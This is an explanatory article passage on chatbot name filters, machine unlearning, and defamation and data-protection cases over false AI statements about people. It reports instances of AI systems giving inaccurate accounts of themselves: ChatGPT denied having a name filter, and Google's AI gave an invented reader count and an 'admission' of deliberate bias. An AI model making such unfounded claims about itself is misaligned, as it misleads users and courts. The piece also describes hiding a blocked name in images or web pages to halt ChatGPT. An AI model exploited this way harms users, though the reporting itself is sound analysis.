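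OpenAI would not discuss individual cases. A spokesman said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). The company did say that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it had lifted that block by 3 December.

Zittrain got a fuller answer by asking people he knew at OpenAI, as he describes in an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). OpenAI told him that the list was tiny and that names got onto it either through privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. The abrupt stop came from a patch that OpenAI had made in early 2023 and hardly changed since. Apparently, the company spot-checked a few professors' names around that time, including Zittrain's, and saw something bad enough to add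 him to the list. OpenAI said it planned to build something more refined.

OpenAI therefore used the same crude tool both to hide facts that somebody wanted to keep private and to prevent falsehoods. A person who wants privacy may be glad if ChatGPT never mentions them, but the block on Hood's name also hid the fact that he had reported the bribes, which he had an interest in people knowing.

OpenAI confirmed only that it had unblocked "David Mayer". The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that other names still caused errors afterwards. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, still presented Turley as a name that ChatGPT would not mention, but it relied at least partly on his December 2024 column. It is unclear whether the other five names are still blocked in late 2026.

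### A check on the text, with the model unchanged

With this kind of filter, the model writes its answer as usual while separate software checks the text against a list of names and stops the conversation if it finds a match.

Two observations support this explanation for ChatGPT. The names caused no errors when Ars Technica used OpenAI's models through the developer interface, so the block was part of the ChatGPT product. 404 Media reports that the error also occurred when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt does not contain the blocked name, so the name in the model's output probably triggered the error.

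The model also had no information about the filter. After OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", several other names still ended the chat. But when The New York Times then asked ChatGPT about the episode, it replied that it could normally mention any name.

The filter does not change the model's weights, so whatever made the model connect Hood with a conviction may remain. The filter also misses answers that describe him by his job but not his name, and it does not protect him in other companies' products that use the model without the filter.

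On the other hand, a filter avoids the shift in probability that makes unlearning dangerous for people close to the target. In the fraud example, the model names A in 90 answers out of 100 and B in 6. A filter on A's name stops the 90 answers and leaves the other 10 unchanged, so B is still blamed in 6. Suppressing A in the model itself could raise that number to 60.

This advantage disappears if users try again. Suppose that everyone whose chat ends opens a new one and repeats the question until they get an answer. They never see the answers that name A, so 6 of every 10 answers they finally read blame B. A filter that silently asked the model for another answer, instead of showing an error, would produce the same result on the user's first attempt. An irritating error message is much safer for B than a silent replacement. The calculation assumes that the software picks words at random according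 to their probabilities, and no news report describes anyone testing ChatGPT in this way.

### What happens to the other David Mayers

A filter that matches a name affects everyone who has that name. Ars Technica estimates that there are probably hundreds or thousands of people called David Mayer. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, because the name would have triggered an error that ended the whole task.

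One David Mayer was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. Until OpenAI lifted its block on the name, a student who asked ChatGPT about his academic work would have got an error. Afterwards, ChatGPT could mention that work. This kind of filter typically harms namesakes by blocking true and useful answers about them, not by producing false ones.

People can also use the block against other users. The engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in barely legible type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica points out that a website could keep ChatGPT away by including a blocked name in its text. By the same logic, a plumber named Brian Hood who put his name on his website would have kept ChatGPT from reading it.

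Misattribution usually harms a person more than a name filter does. Someone who reads that a person committed fraud has no reason to suspect an error, whereas a chat that breaks off is obviously malfunctioning. A filter is also easy to undo, as the quick unblocking of "David Mayer" shows, while attempts to repair altered models have brought back unlearned material or caused damage elsewhere. But a filter affects everyone who shares the name every time it comes up, while misattribution affects only some people in some answers.

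That can become serious if many services rely on the same list. Professor Mayer had already experienced something similar, for reasons unrelated to AI. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used Mayer's name as an alias, and Mayer's family told The New York Times that this disrupted his travel plans, froze financial transactions and blocked his academic correspondence. The shared name could cause these problems even if nobody believed that Mayer, a professor in his nineties, was the rebel. The trouble continued long after the rebel died, until Mayer's own death.

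Leaving a block unexplained can also start rumours. Five threads about the block appeared on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories, many of them about David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, though no evidence connected him with it. Even Turley counts the English professor David Mayer among the people whose names ChatGPT blocked. OpenAI has never said which David Mayer, if any in particular, its tool was meant to protect.

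### Removing information and suppressing it

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; shorter version at NeurIPS 2025) distinguishes between removal and suppression, two goals that people often confuse. Removal means that certain training data no longer influence the model's weights, which in practice requires training a new model without those data or using a technique with equivalent guarantees. Suppression means that certain content becomes less likely to reach the user, which a developer can achieve by altering the model or putting a filter around it.

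By this definition, gradient ascent, NPO and name swaps are all suppression, although researchers call them unlearning. They change the model's weights but don't guarantee that the target's data no longer influence those weights.

If somebody withdraws consent to the use of their data, filtering the model's output leaves the data in the model and their influence on the weights intact. Removing the data, however, does not guarantee that the same information will never appear in the output. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can produce a phone number it has never seen, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. In another of their examples, a company retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters that person's address and age, and the model infers a health condition from what it has learned about similar people.

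Removal has another problem when a model invents an accusation, because the training data may contain nothing false to remove, and removing true material could make the next answer worse. Turley could not have asked OpenAI to delete the article that accused him, because it never existed. The reports about the bribery case did exist, and Hood could have asked OpenAI to delete them, but they could have taught the model what he really did. Suppression fits these complaints better, provided that it blocks only the accusation and not every sentence containing the name.

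But Bogen and colleagues point out that a suppression filter has to contain the information it blocks, so a person who wants a company to forget their name ends up on a list of names the company keeps. Filters also don't come with models whose weights anyone can download, so each developer who uses such a model would have to install one. Legal rights to erasure and correction may call for removal in one case and suppression in another. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether a company made a reasonable effort rather than whether the result was perfect.

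### Which person a request is about

A removal request usually gives a name, which may not be enough to identify one person. When a website deletes a user account, it can find the records linked to that account, but training text isn't labeled by the person it describes. Bogen and colleagues ask which pictures a company should remove when someone wants their photographs taken out of the training data: only those that show that person alone, or also family pictures and pictures where the person stands in the background. The same question arises for text, and it is harder to answer when people share a name. A search for "David Mayer" would return pages about the professor, the heir and probably the rebel who borrowed the name.

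A more precise filter could use a second model to judge whether an answer is about the right person. It would still make mistakes, and for common names most of these would be blocked answers about namesakes. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 answers contain "Brian Hood" and 100 of them are about the mayor. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest blocks 95 answers about the mayor and 45 about other people. If only 10 of the 1,000 are about the mayor, about five out of six blocked answers are about somebody else. This is still far better for the namesakes than filtering on the name alone, which would block every answer about them, but it occasionally lets through an answer about the mayor. A real filter would probably do worse on private individuals because it has little information about them.

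To unlearn one person, a developer must first sort the documents by person, because unlearning will also target any page about a namesake that ends up in the forget set. Even if the forget set is sorted perfectly, the altered model can't determine from a question such as "Who is David Mayer?" which of the namesakes is meant. The developer could add facts about the namesakes to the retain set, but would need to know that they exist and which of the facts about them are true.

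Lu and colleagues tried to erase Bill Clinton's face while keeping Bill Murray's, which is an easier version of this problem because the surnames differ. A stricter test could use two invented people with the same full name, one a dentist and the other a convicted fraudster. Researchers would train a model on both, use unlearning to remove the fraudster, and then ask about each person with and without the occupation. They would count how often the model still answered correctly about the dentist, how often it abstained, and how often it attributed the fraud to the dentist.

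## Defamation suits over chatbots in the United States

Mark Walters, whose name ChatGPT did not block, sued OpenAI in 2023 over a false accusation and lost two years later. Other plaintiffs have since got further, mainly against Google. By June 2026, the law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine American libel suits over AI output (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The suits described here all concern ordinary errors by commercial products. As of early December 2026, there is no known suit over a model that a developer had altered by unlearning or knowledge editing, so how a court would treat one can only be inferred.

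### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, and libel is its written form. The details differ between states, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the statement was false and about them, that somebody else received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

Suppose a developer has removed A from a model, and the model now tells a user that the fraud was committed by B, the accountant who reported it. The answer is a false statement of fact, not an opinion. It is also about B if readers can tell which person the name refers to, as they can when the answer mentions B's employer. A common name with no further details might not be enough to identify anyone. If the substitute name is invented, a real person who shares it, such as a dentist in another town, would likewise have to show that readers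 took the dentist for the fraudster.

Lawyers call communication to someone other than the person defamed "publication", and one reader is enough. B's own searches do not count, so screenshots of them would not prove publication. B could show harm by pointing to a lost client or to distress. In Delaware, as Judge Adams explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), plaintiffs need not prove a specific loss for certain kinds of accusation, but Tennessee's courts do not presume damage.

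The required fault depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to prove negligence, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability without fault. Public figures have to prove actual malice, a standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require ill will. Recklessness requires that the defendant had serious doubts about the truth, so carelessness is not enough.

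A person can be a public figure with respect to a single controversy. B would probably count as a private person even after testifying at A's trial. *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979) concerned a man whom a book had wrongly listed as a Soviet agent. The Supreme Court held that he was not a public figure, even though newspapers had reported years earlier that he failed to appear before a grand jury investigating espionage.

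Actual malice is hard to prove even when a human writer names the wrong person. In April 2026 the television judge Judy Sheindlin lost a defamation suit against the companies behind two tabloids (Bloomberg Law, *Court Kills 'Judge Judy' Defamation Suit Over Tabloid Articles*, 2026). A reporter had misidentified her as someone who appears in a documentary series about the Menendez brothers, who murdered their parents. Publishers do sometimes lose, and in August Fortune (2026) carried a report of a verdict against The New York Times in favour of a man who said its reporting had forever linked him with a murder. The newspaper said it had not lost an American defamation suit over an article in more than 50 years.

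### A lawsuit that did not involve Mark Walters

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes and campaigns for gun rights. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that it could not open his link. After further requests, it produced a summary that said Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of anything.

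This closely resembles misattribution by an altered model, because the lawsuit was real and the output put the wrong person in it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, mentions that Walters was also a media spokesman for the foundation, so texts about the foundation probably mention him, just as texts about the fraud mention B.

OpenAI first argued that ChatGPT's output is "probabilistic" and so can never assert a fact. It also called the product a private drafting tool whose users own what it writes, which would mean that OpenAI publishes nothing. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) describes both arguments. If a court accepted either, no chatbot could defame anyone. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue in January 2024 but gave no reasons.

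In May 2025 the same court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed evidence allows only one result. Judge Cason gave three independent grounds.

The output did not defame Walters because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had displayed general warnings about errors and, according to the think tank AEI, had told Riehl that it had no information from the period when the plaintiffs filed the lawsuit. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce false information. According to the ABA Journal, he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

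**OpenAI was not at fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, so he could not show negligence. He argued that it was negligent to release a model that OpenAI knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had described Walters as a nationally known public figure, and Cason agreed that he had to prove actual malice. He could not, because he did not dispute testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors.

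Walters conceded in his testimony that he had suffered no harm. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), an overview by a law firm, cites the decision as evidence that early results favour AI developers. But the decision comes from a single trial court, and Walters had an unusually weak case. The only person who read the summary had a copy of the document, doubted the summary and checked it. A bank that asks a chatbot about B before granting a loan may have nothing to compare the answer with, and may refuse the loan without telling B why.

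The post on Goldman's blog also points out that the ruling on negligence is circular. If courts measure a company's care by industry practice, the largest companies set the standard they must meet. This could matter a great deal for unlearning, since most published tests do not count false statements about third parties.

### Starbuck's 22 statements

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, first complained to Google in December 2023, when its chatbot Bard linked him with a white supremacist. A Google employee tried to help him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unsuccessful and had resigned. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) accuses Google of spreading lies about him for nearly two years.

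The suit is about 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to these statements, several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, he had a criminal record, he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the products invented all of this, along with the sources they cited. Google has not argued that any of it is true. Claims Journal describes the case as one about Bard, but the statements from Bard are not among the 22 and matter only as possible evidence that Google already knew about the problem.

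Google asked the court to dismiss the case for three reasons, and Adams rejected all of them on 24 July 2026. Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not described any specific damage. Adams answered that emotional distress is enough even under Tennessee law, and that Starbuck had described his fear of being attacked over crimes he did not commit.

Google also argued that the complaint did not identify who had received the statements. Starbuck had mentioned two unnamed people who approached him about things they had read. He had also asked Google's AI how many people had received false information about him, and it had answered 2,843,917. Google objected that Starbuck could not rely on this figure while claiming that the AI habitually made false statements. Adams accepted the figure for now, because a Delaware court must assume at this stage that a complaint is true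 and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Federal courts apply a stricter test, which requires a claim to be plausible.

The number is probably worthless as evidence. A language model generates numbers the same way it generates other text, and it would need access to usage records to report accurately how many people had seen a statement. ChatGPT likewise had no information about the filter that OpenAI had put around it. The same doubt applies to the "admission" by Google's AI that the company had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics Google's executives disagree with. Adams called this theory sensational but declined to reject it before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, also singles it out as a novel way to prove actual malice.

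Google's third argument was that Starbuck had not alleged facts showing actual malice. On this point, his letters to Google matter more than anything the chatbot wrote. He sent them to the company's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Volokh had pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that continuing to publish after such a warning might show actual malice, and that the company's knowledge counts, not the AI's. Adams reasoned similarly. The letters may have listed the same accusations and reached the people responsible for the output, who may have been able to stop the accusations and done nothing. Adams had not seen the letters, and whether any of this happened is a matter for discovery.

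Starbuck will eventually have to prove that particular people at Google had the required knowledge. Adams noted that courts have hardly considered who those people are when a machine writes the statement. Proving this might be easier in a case about an altered model, because B's lawyers could ask for the forget set, the list of substitutes, the test results and the names of the people who approved them.

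Google also complained that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring that explanation at this stage. The question is still fair for a trial, because removing a falsehood from a model can produce another, as gradient ascent often did in the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues. A filter that blocks certain accusations next to Starbuck's name would be crude but much easier to build.

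The ruling did not decide whether the statements were false or whether Google is liable for them. Google had agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

### Keene, Battle and Wolf River

James Keene's suit against Google is the closest to B's situation. The television series *Black Bird* is based on Keene's time as a prison informant, when he befriended a suspected serial killer to get information from him. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described Keene as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. The summaries probably confused the informant with the man he informed on, much as ChatGPT described the whistleblower Brian Hood as one of the culprits.

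Keene says he complained several times from May 2025 and that Google apologised privately, calling the statements an unknown error. In June 2026, an Overview allegedly still described him as having a life sentence. In July, another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in September a third called him a former "kingpin" of the drug trade. Keene denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. The changing accusations make warnings harder to use as evidence of what a company knew, because a company that knows its product wrongly calls someone a murderer may not know that it will also call him a gun dealer.

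Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, treating Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google by the following day.

Volokh describes *Battle v. Microsoft* as a case in which AI output merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names. This can happen without any unlearning, so a developer who picks a substitute's name at random adds to an existing risk. By contrast, the two suits that brought Volokh's count to nine allege that AI summaries overstated accusations in published documents, a kind of claim newspapers have long faced.

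Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which would be the kind of measurable loss Walters lacked. The case is in its early stages. A post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models* reports that Google missed a key deadline and that a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court. German publishers brought a similar complaint in Munich after an Overview confused them with another company (UTS, 2026).

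Before suing Google, Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he was at the Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. The settlement set no precedent and gives little indication of how a court would have ruled.

### When the developer chose B

In the suits so far, there is no evidence that anyone at the company decided what its model would write about the plaintiff. Starbuck alleges that someone did, but he relies mainly on the chatbot's own output. A developer does select a substitute, however, either by hand or with a program. The table below compares four developers whose models falsely name B as the fraudster. The assessments are inferences from the cases above, since no court has ruled on an altered model.

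| What the developer did | What it knew | Negligence | Actual malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released an unaltered model that names B unprompted | That models make mistakes | Hard to prove, as in Walters | Very unlikely |
| Removed A and did not check whom the model now names | That a removal may shift blame to others | Arguable | Unlikely, unless it avoided the check on purpose |
| Removed A, saw B's name in 60 of 100 test answers and released the model | That the model often accuses B falsely | Strong case | Strong case |
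| Trained the model to answer with B's name, knowing who B was | That the new answer is false | Strong case | Strongest case |

Walters lost on actual malice because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false. A test that shows B's name in 60 of 100 answers would be such evidence. The developer might reply that it never saw the answer a particular user received, but that reply is weak if the test used the same question that user asked.

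The developer that trained the model to name B is in a worse position still. It removed A because the original answer was A, so it knew that any other name was false. It also intended the training to produce the accusation against B, whereas OpenAI was trying to prevent the kind of error that affected Walters. Actual malice does not require ill will, so even a good reason, such as complying with A's request for erasure, is no defence to knowingly publishing a falsehood. The developer could also have met A's request by training the model to answer "I don't know" or give a vague description.

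The case is less clear if the developer picked B's name from a list of invented names and didn't know that B existed. The developer still knew that the answer was false, but not that it accused a real person. A private plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have searched for the name first. English law has traditionally been harder on publishers who name a real person by accident.

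The rules on actual malice could also give developers a reason not to test. If the plaintiff is a public figure, a company that finds B's name in its test results and releases the model anyway is easier to sue than one that never tested. The Supreme Court limited this advantage in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), which distinguishes merely failing to investigate from deliberately avoiding the truth. A developer that drops a planned test because it expects bad results might be deliberately avoiding the truth, though B would need internal messages or testimony to prove why it dropped the test.

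When the plaintiff is a private person like B, the developer has the opposite incentive, because skipping an easy test may itself be negligent. Walters had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. B could offer some by citing published methods, such as Jia and colleagues' count of wrong names, and having an expert explain that a similar check takes little work. The developer could answer that hardly any developers run such a check, and a court that relies heavily on industry practice might accept that. Evidence that one large company tests for misattribution could therefore help plaintiffs suing other developers.

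Comparing the altered model with the original would also help show what caused the accusation. In the fraud example, the accusation against B appears in 6 out of 100 answers from the original model and 60 out of 100 from the altered one. The developer could argue that some users would have read the accusation anyway, but its alteration would have caused most of the increase.

### Warnings and sceptical readers

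A developer's most general defence is that it warned users. When Riehl used ChatGPT, a disclaimer under the text box said that it might produce inaccurate information about people. Google similarly argued in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The post on Goldman's blog observes that libel suits against chatbots would be pointless if disclaimers were a sufficient defence.

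Disclaimers have protected defendants less since Walters, at least early in a case. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers because nothing in the record showed what they said or who had seen them. In Keene's case, the court treated it as disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Google may still win on this point in both cases once it produces the evidence. Inforrm, a British blog on media law, suggests that the defence could weaken as people trust AI more and check it less.

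B has a further answer if the substitution was deliberate. A warning that AI can make mistakes covers accidents, but readers won't learn from it that the developer trained the model to give a false name. On a related problem in Starbuck's claim, Adams noted that Google offered no case law on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. A more specific warning, such as "we have changed some names in this model", would be more honest, but it would probably lead users to ask whose names had changed, which A would not want.

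States differ on whether a reader must have believed the statement. Riehl's disbelief helped to defeat Walters's claim in Georgia. In Delaware, according to Adams, the plaintiff does not have to prove that a reader believed the accusation. This helps B if the developer finds a user who did not believe the answer. But B must still find someone who read it, which is hard because people use chatbots in private and two users can get different answers to the same question. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two people in the complaint would eventually have to give their names and testify.

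Given these rulings, B would do well to write to the developer as soon as B learns of the accusation, quoting the false answer and asking for a correction. A specific letter makes it harder for the developer to claim that nobody there knew about the answer. Walters lost any chance of punitive damages because he sent no such request. Starbuck did send letters, and they are central to his case.

### Section 230

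Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that others provide. If a social network user posts that someone committed fraud, that person can sue the user but generally not the network. It is an open question whether a company gets the same protection when its own model writes the accusation.

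Neither Walters nor Starbuck settled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. Cason decided for OpenAI on other grounds, and Google did not invoke Section 230 when it sought dismissal in Delaware. Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the law does not protect such content. Its wording supports him, because it denies protection to anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT invented the embezzlement case against Walters, so OpenAI could not have attributed it to another author.

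A company has a better argument when its model closely repeats a false statement from a website, since the accusation then comes from the site. It could also argue that the user supplied the accusation by asking whether B helped with the fraud, and that the model only answered "yes". This seems less convincing, because the user only asked a question and the model's answer turned it into an assertion.

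Two recent cases from outside defamation law concern the limits of Section 230's protection. *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) discusses a case about platforms that give advertisers AI tools for generating advertisements, and its title suggests that the case could expose such platforms to more suits. In a decision reprinted in *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), a court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar claims that Meta had induced compulsive use by children and misled the public about safety. Those claims were about Meta's own conduct, and a suit over a model's output could take the same approach.

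A developer would probably find it harder to claim this protection for an altered model than for an unaltered one, though this is again an inference. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a website operator would lose the protection by deleting the word "not" from a user's message that somebody did not steal an artwork, because the edit makes the message libellous. Replacing A's name with B's has a similar effect. The websites in the training data correctly named A as the fraudster, and the accusation against B exists only because the developer changed the name.

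## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews and European data protection law

In May 2026 a German court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. The summaries had attributed other firms' practices to the publishers, much as an altered model might attribute one party's fraud to another. European data protection law gives further rights to individuals, but not to companies like the publishers. The rulings and complaints in this section all concern ordinary errors by commercial products, so applying them to altered models requires inference.

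### Other firms' scams

The Regional Court of Munich I issued the judgment, LG München I (2026). The plaintiffs are a publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond. The publishing house has 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and GeraMond publishes books and magazines about technology and history. When a user typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

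On 20 and 26 January 2026, searches for the two words together produced Overviews that began with "Yes". They described the business as known for dubious practices, such as tricking customers into subscriptions, demanding money from people who had already paid, and billing for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. The source at the top was a law firm's warning about a different company and did not mention the publishers.

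The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by e-mail. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, but a search on 10 February still returned similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the ruling, the Overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that came up in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to machine learning.

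### Why the summary counted as Google's own statement

Under German case law, a search engine that only links to other people's pages has to act once someone reports an obvious violation. A company that makes a statement itself is directly responsible for it, and a plaintiff does not have to prove fault to have it stopped. Google argued that it was only showing other people's information.

The court disagreed, mainly because the Overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Nothing on those pages connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of often changing their names. The Overviews also answered the query with a "yes", arranged the material under their own headings and advised readers what to do. The court attributed the result to Google because it had introduced the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms. Vetrugno (2026),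 in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

Germany's highest civil court limited the duties of search engines in 2018 for two reasons: the internet would be unusable without search engines, and they cannot investigate pages written by strangers. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Overviews, because ordinary links already make the internet usable and Google can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting anyone. They also pointed out that if Google were not liable, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. B would be in the same position, because the news reports in the training data correctly name A.

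The judges left open whether Google had to check an Overview before anyone complained, since the publishers had complained twice. But they would not limit the duty to obvious violations once someone had complained. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than whose statement an Overview is.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a false statement remains unlawful even if readers could disprove it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misleading headline that readers could have checked against the article inside. It added that Overviews would be of little use if users had to check every link. The judges also noted that the text contained no hint that it might be unreliable. They did not have to decide whether a prominent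 warning beside the accusation would have helped Google, but judging by their reasoning, it probably would not have helped much.

The burden of proof also favored the publishers. Because most of the factual claims damaged their reputation, Google had to prove them true. It submitted bad customer reviews, but these were mostly about poor service, and the court did not accept anonymous reviews as proof. Some of the accusations were opinions, but the court gave them little protection because they rested on false factual claims and came from an algorithm rather than a person's convictions.

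### The order, the appeal and a different view from Berlin

The order is an interim injunction, which a court grants after a quick review of the evidence. It prohibits Google from repeating the listed claims in Overviews like the two in the case, and each violation can cost up to €250,000. The order is not limited to Germany and includes no damages.

The publishers lost on two points. They had to disprove the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and they did not. The other claim did not appear in either Overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

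Google objected that the disputed texts had already disappeared. The court replied that the algorithms might produce them again and that Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent this. The same reasoning would help B if a developer retrained its model after a complaint and then asked the court to drop the case.

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and had described the case as concerning "specific and narrow errors". According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google also said Overviews are designed to reflect information already on the web. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the linked pages did not contain the worst claims. No decision on the appeal seems to have become public by early December 2026.

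Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Overviews and answers in Google's chat-style AI Mode named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court decided that a reasonably attentive user sees these texts as summaries of other people's pages, and that Google does not steer their content.

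The rulings may be compatible. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google had used trademarks in its own commercial communication. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the Berlin texts also largely stayed within what the search results contained, while the Munich texts went beyond it. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that holding companies responsible for every generated text could lead them to block too much. If the difference lies in whether the AI added something new, though, even the Berlin reasoning would do little to protect a developer whose model generates an accusation against B that appears in no source.

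### Accuracy, correction and erasure

The Munich court did not apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects only natural persons and the plaintiffs were companies. For an individual such as B it may be the more important law. It covers any information about an identifiable living person, including false information, and three of its provisions are especially relevant to an altered model:

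| Provision | What a company must do | How A or B could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Keep personal data accurate, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay | The duty protects B even before B complains |
| Article 16, correction | Correct inaccurate data on request, and complete data that are misleadingly incomplete | B can ask for the accusation to be corrected, and perhaps for the model to add that B reported the fraud |
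| Article 17, erasure | Erase data on request on certain grounds, for example if the person withdraws consent or the company used the data unlawfully | A can ask for the conviction to be removed, and B can ask the same for the accusation |

A's request may fail, because Article 17 makes an exception for data necessary for freedom of expression and information. A recent conviction for a large fraud is much more likely to fall under this exception than a minor conviction from twenty years ago.

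Whether data are accurate depends partly on what a company uses them for. A developer might therefore argue that a false sentence about B is not inaccurate data, because a chatbot's purpose is to write plausible text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT that addressed this in 2024. The task force thought users were likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate, whether or not they were. It welcomed warnings about errors but did not consider them enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

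### How A's erasure can harm B

Article 17 may entitle A to have data about A erased, but it does not require the company to replace A's name with somebody else's, and it does not change the company's duties towards B. If the altered model tells users that B committed the fraud, B can demand a correction from the company, even though it was complying with A's request. B can also seek compensation under Article 82, which covers distress as well as financial loss. There is no known decision on such a conflict.

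Most of the conflict disappears if the model responds that it does not know who committed the fraud. Cases are harder when a true statement about B includes something about A. Suppose B wants the model to state that B reported A's fraud. That would describe B's role accurately and completely, but it would also restore the information A had asked the company to remove. The company could instead have the model state that B reported a fraud at the firm, without naming the offender. This protects B's reputation reasonably well, although colleagues of A and B might still be able to guess the name.

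Repairs can also bring the two requests into conflict. Ko and colleagues found that retraining an altered model to fix its failures brought back much of what it was supposed to have unlearned. A developer that retrains the model to correct its answers about B should therefore test again whether the model reveals A's conviction.

If B asks for erasure instead of correction, the model may blame other people more often. In the fraud example, the unaltered model blames A in 90 answers out of 100 and B in 6. Suppose the firm's finance director, who is innocent, is blamed in one of the other 4. If the remaining names keep their ratios, removing A raises the director's share from 1% to 10%, and removing B as well raises it to 25%, even though each request is reasonable on its own.

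Article 15 also creates a practical problem, because it lets B ask a company for any available information about where its data about B came from. An honest answer might be that the accusation appeared after the company had removed A, but this would disclose A's request to B. The company could probably say that it had altered the model without explaining why, but B knows who committed the fraud and may well guess the reason.

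### noyb's complaints

The best-known complaints over false statements come from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna. It filed its first complaint about ChatGPT with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024, after the chatbot repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could only block it by also blocking other information about the person. The names that ended chats in ChatGPT involved the same trade-off. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending in December 2025.

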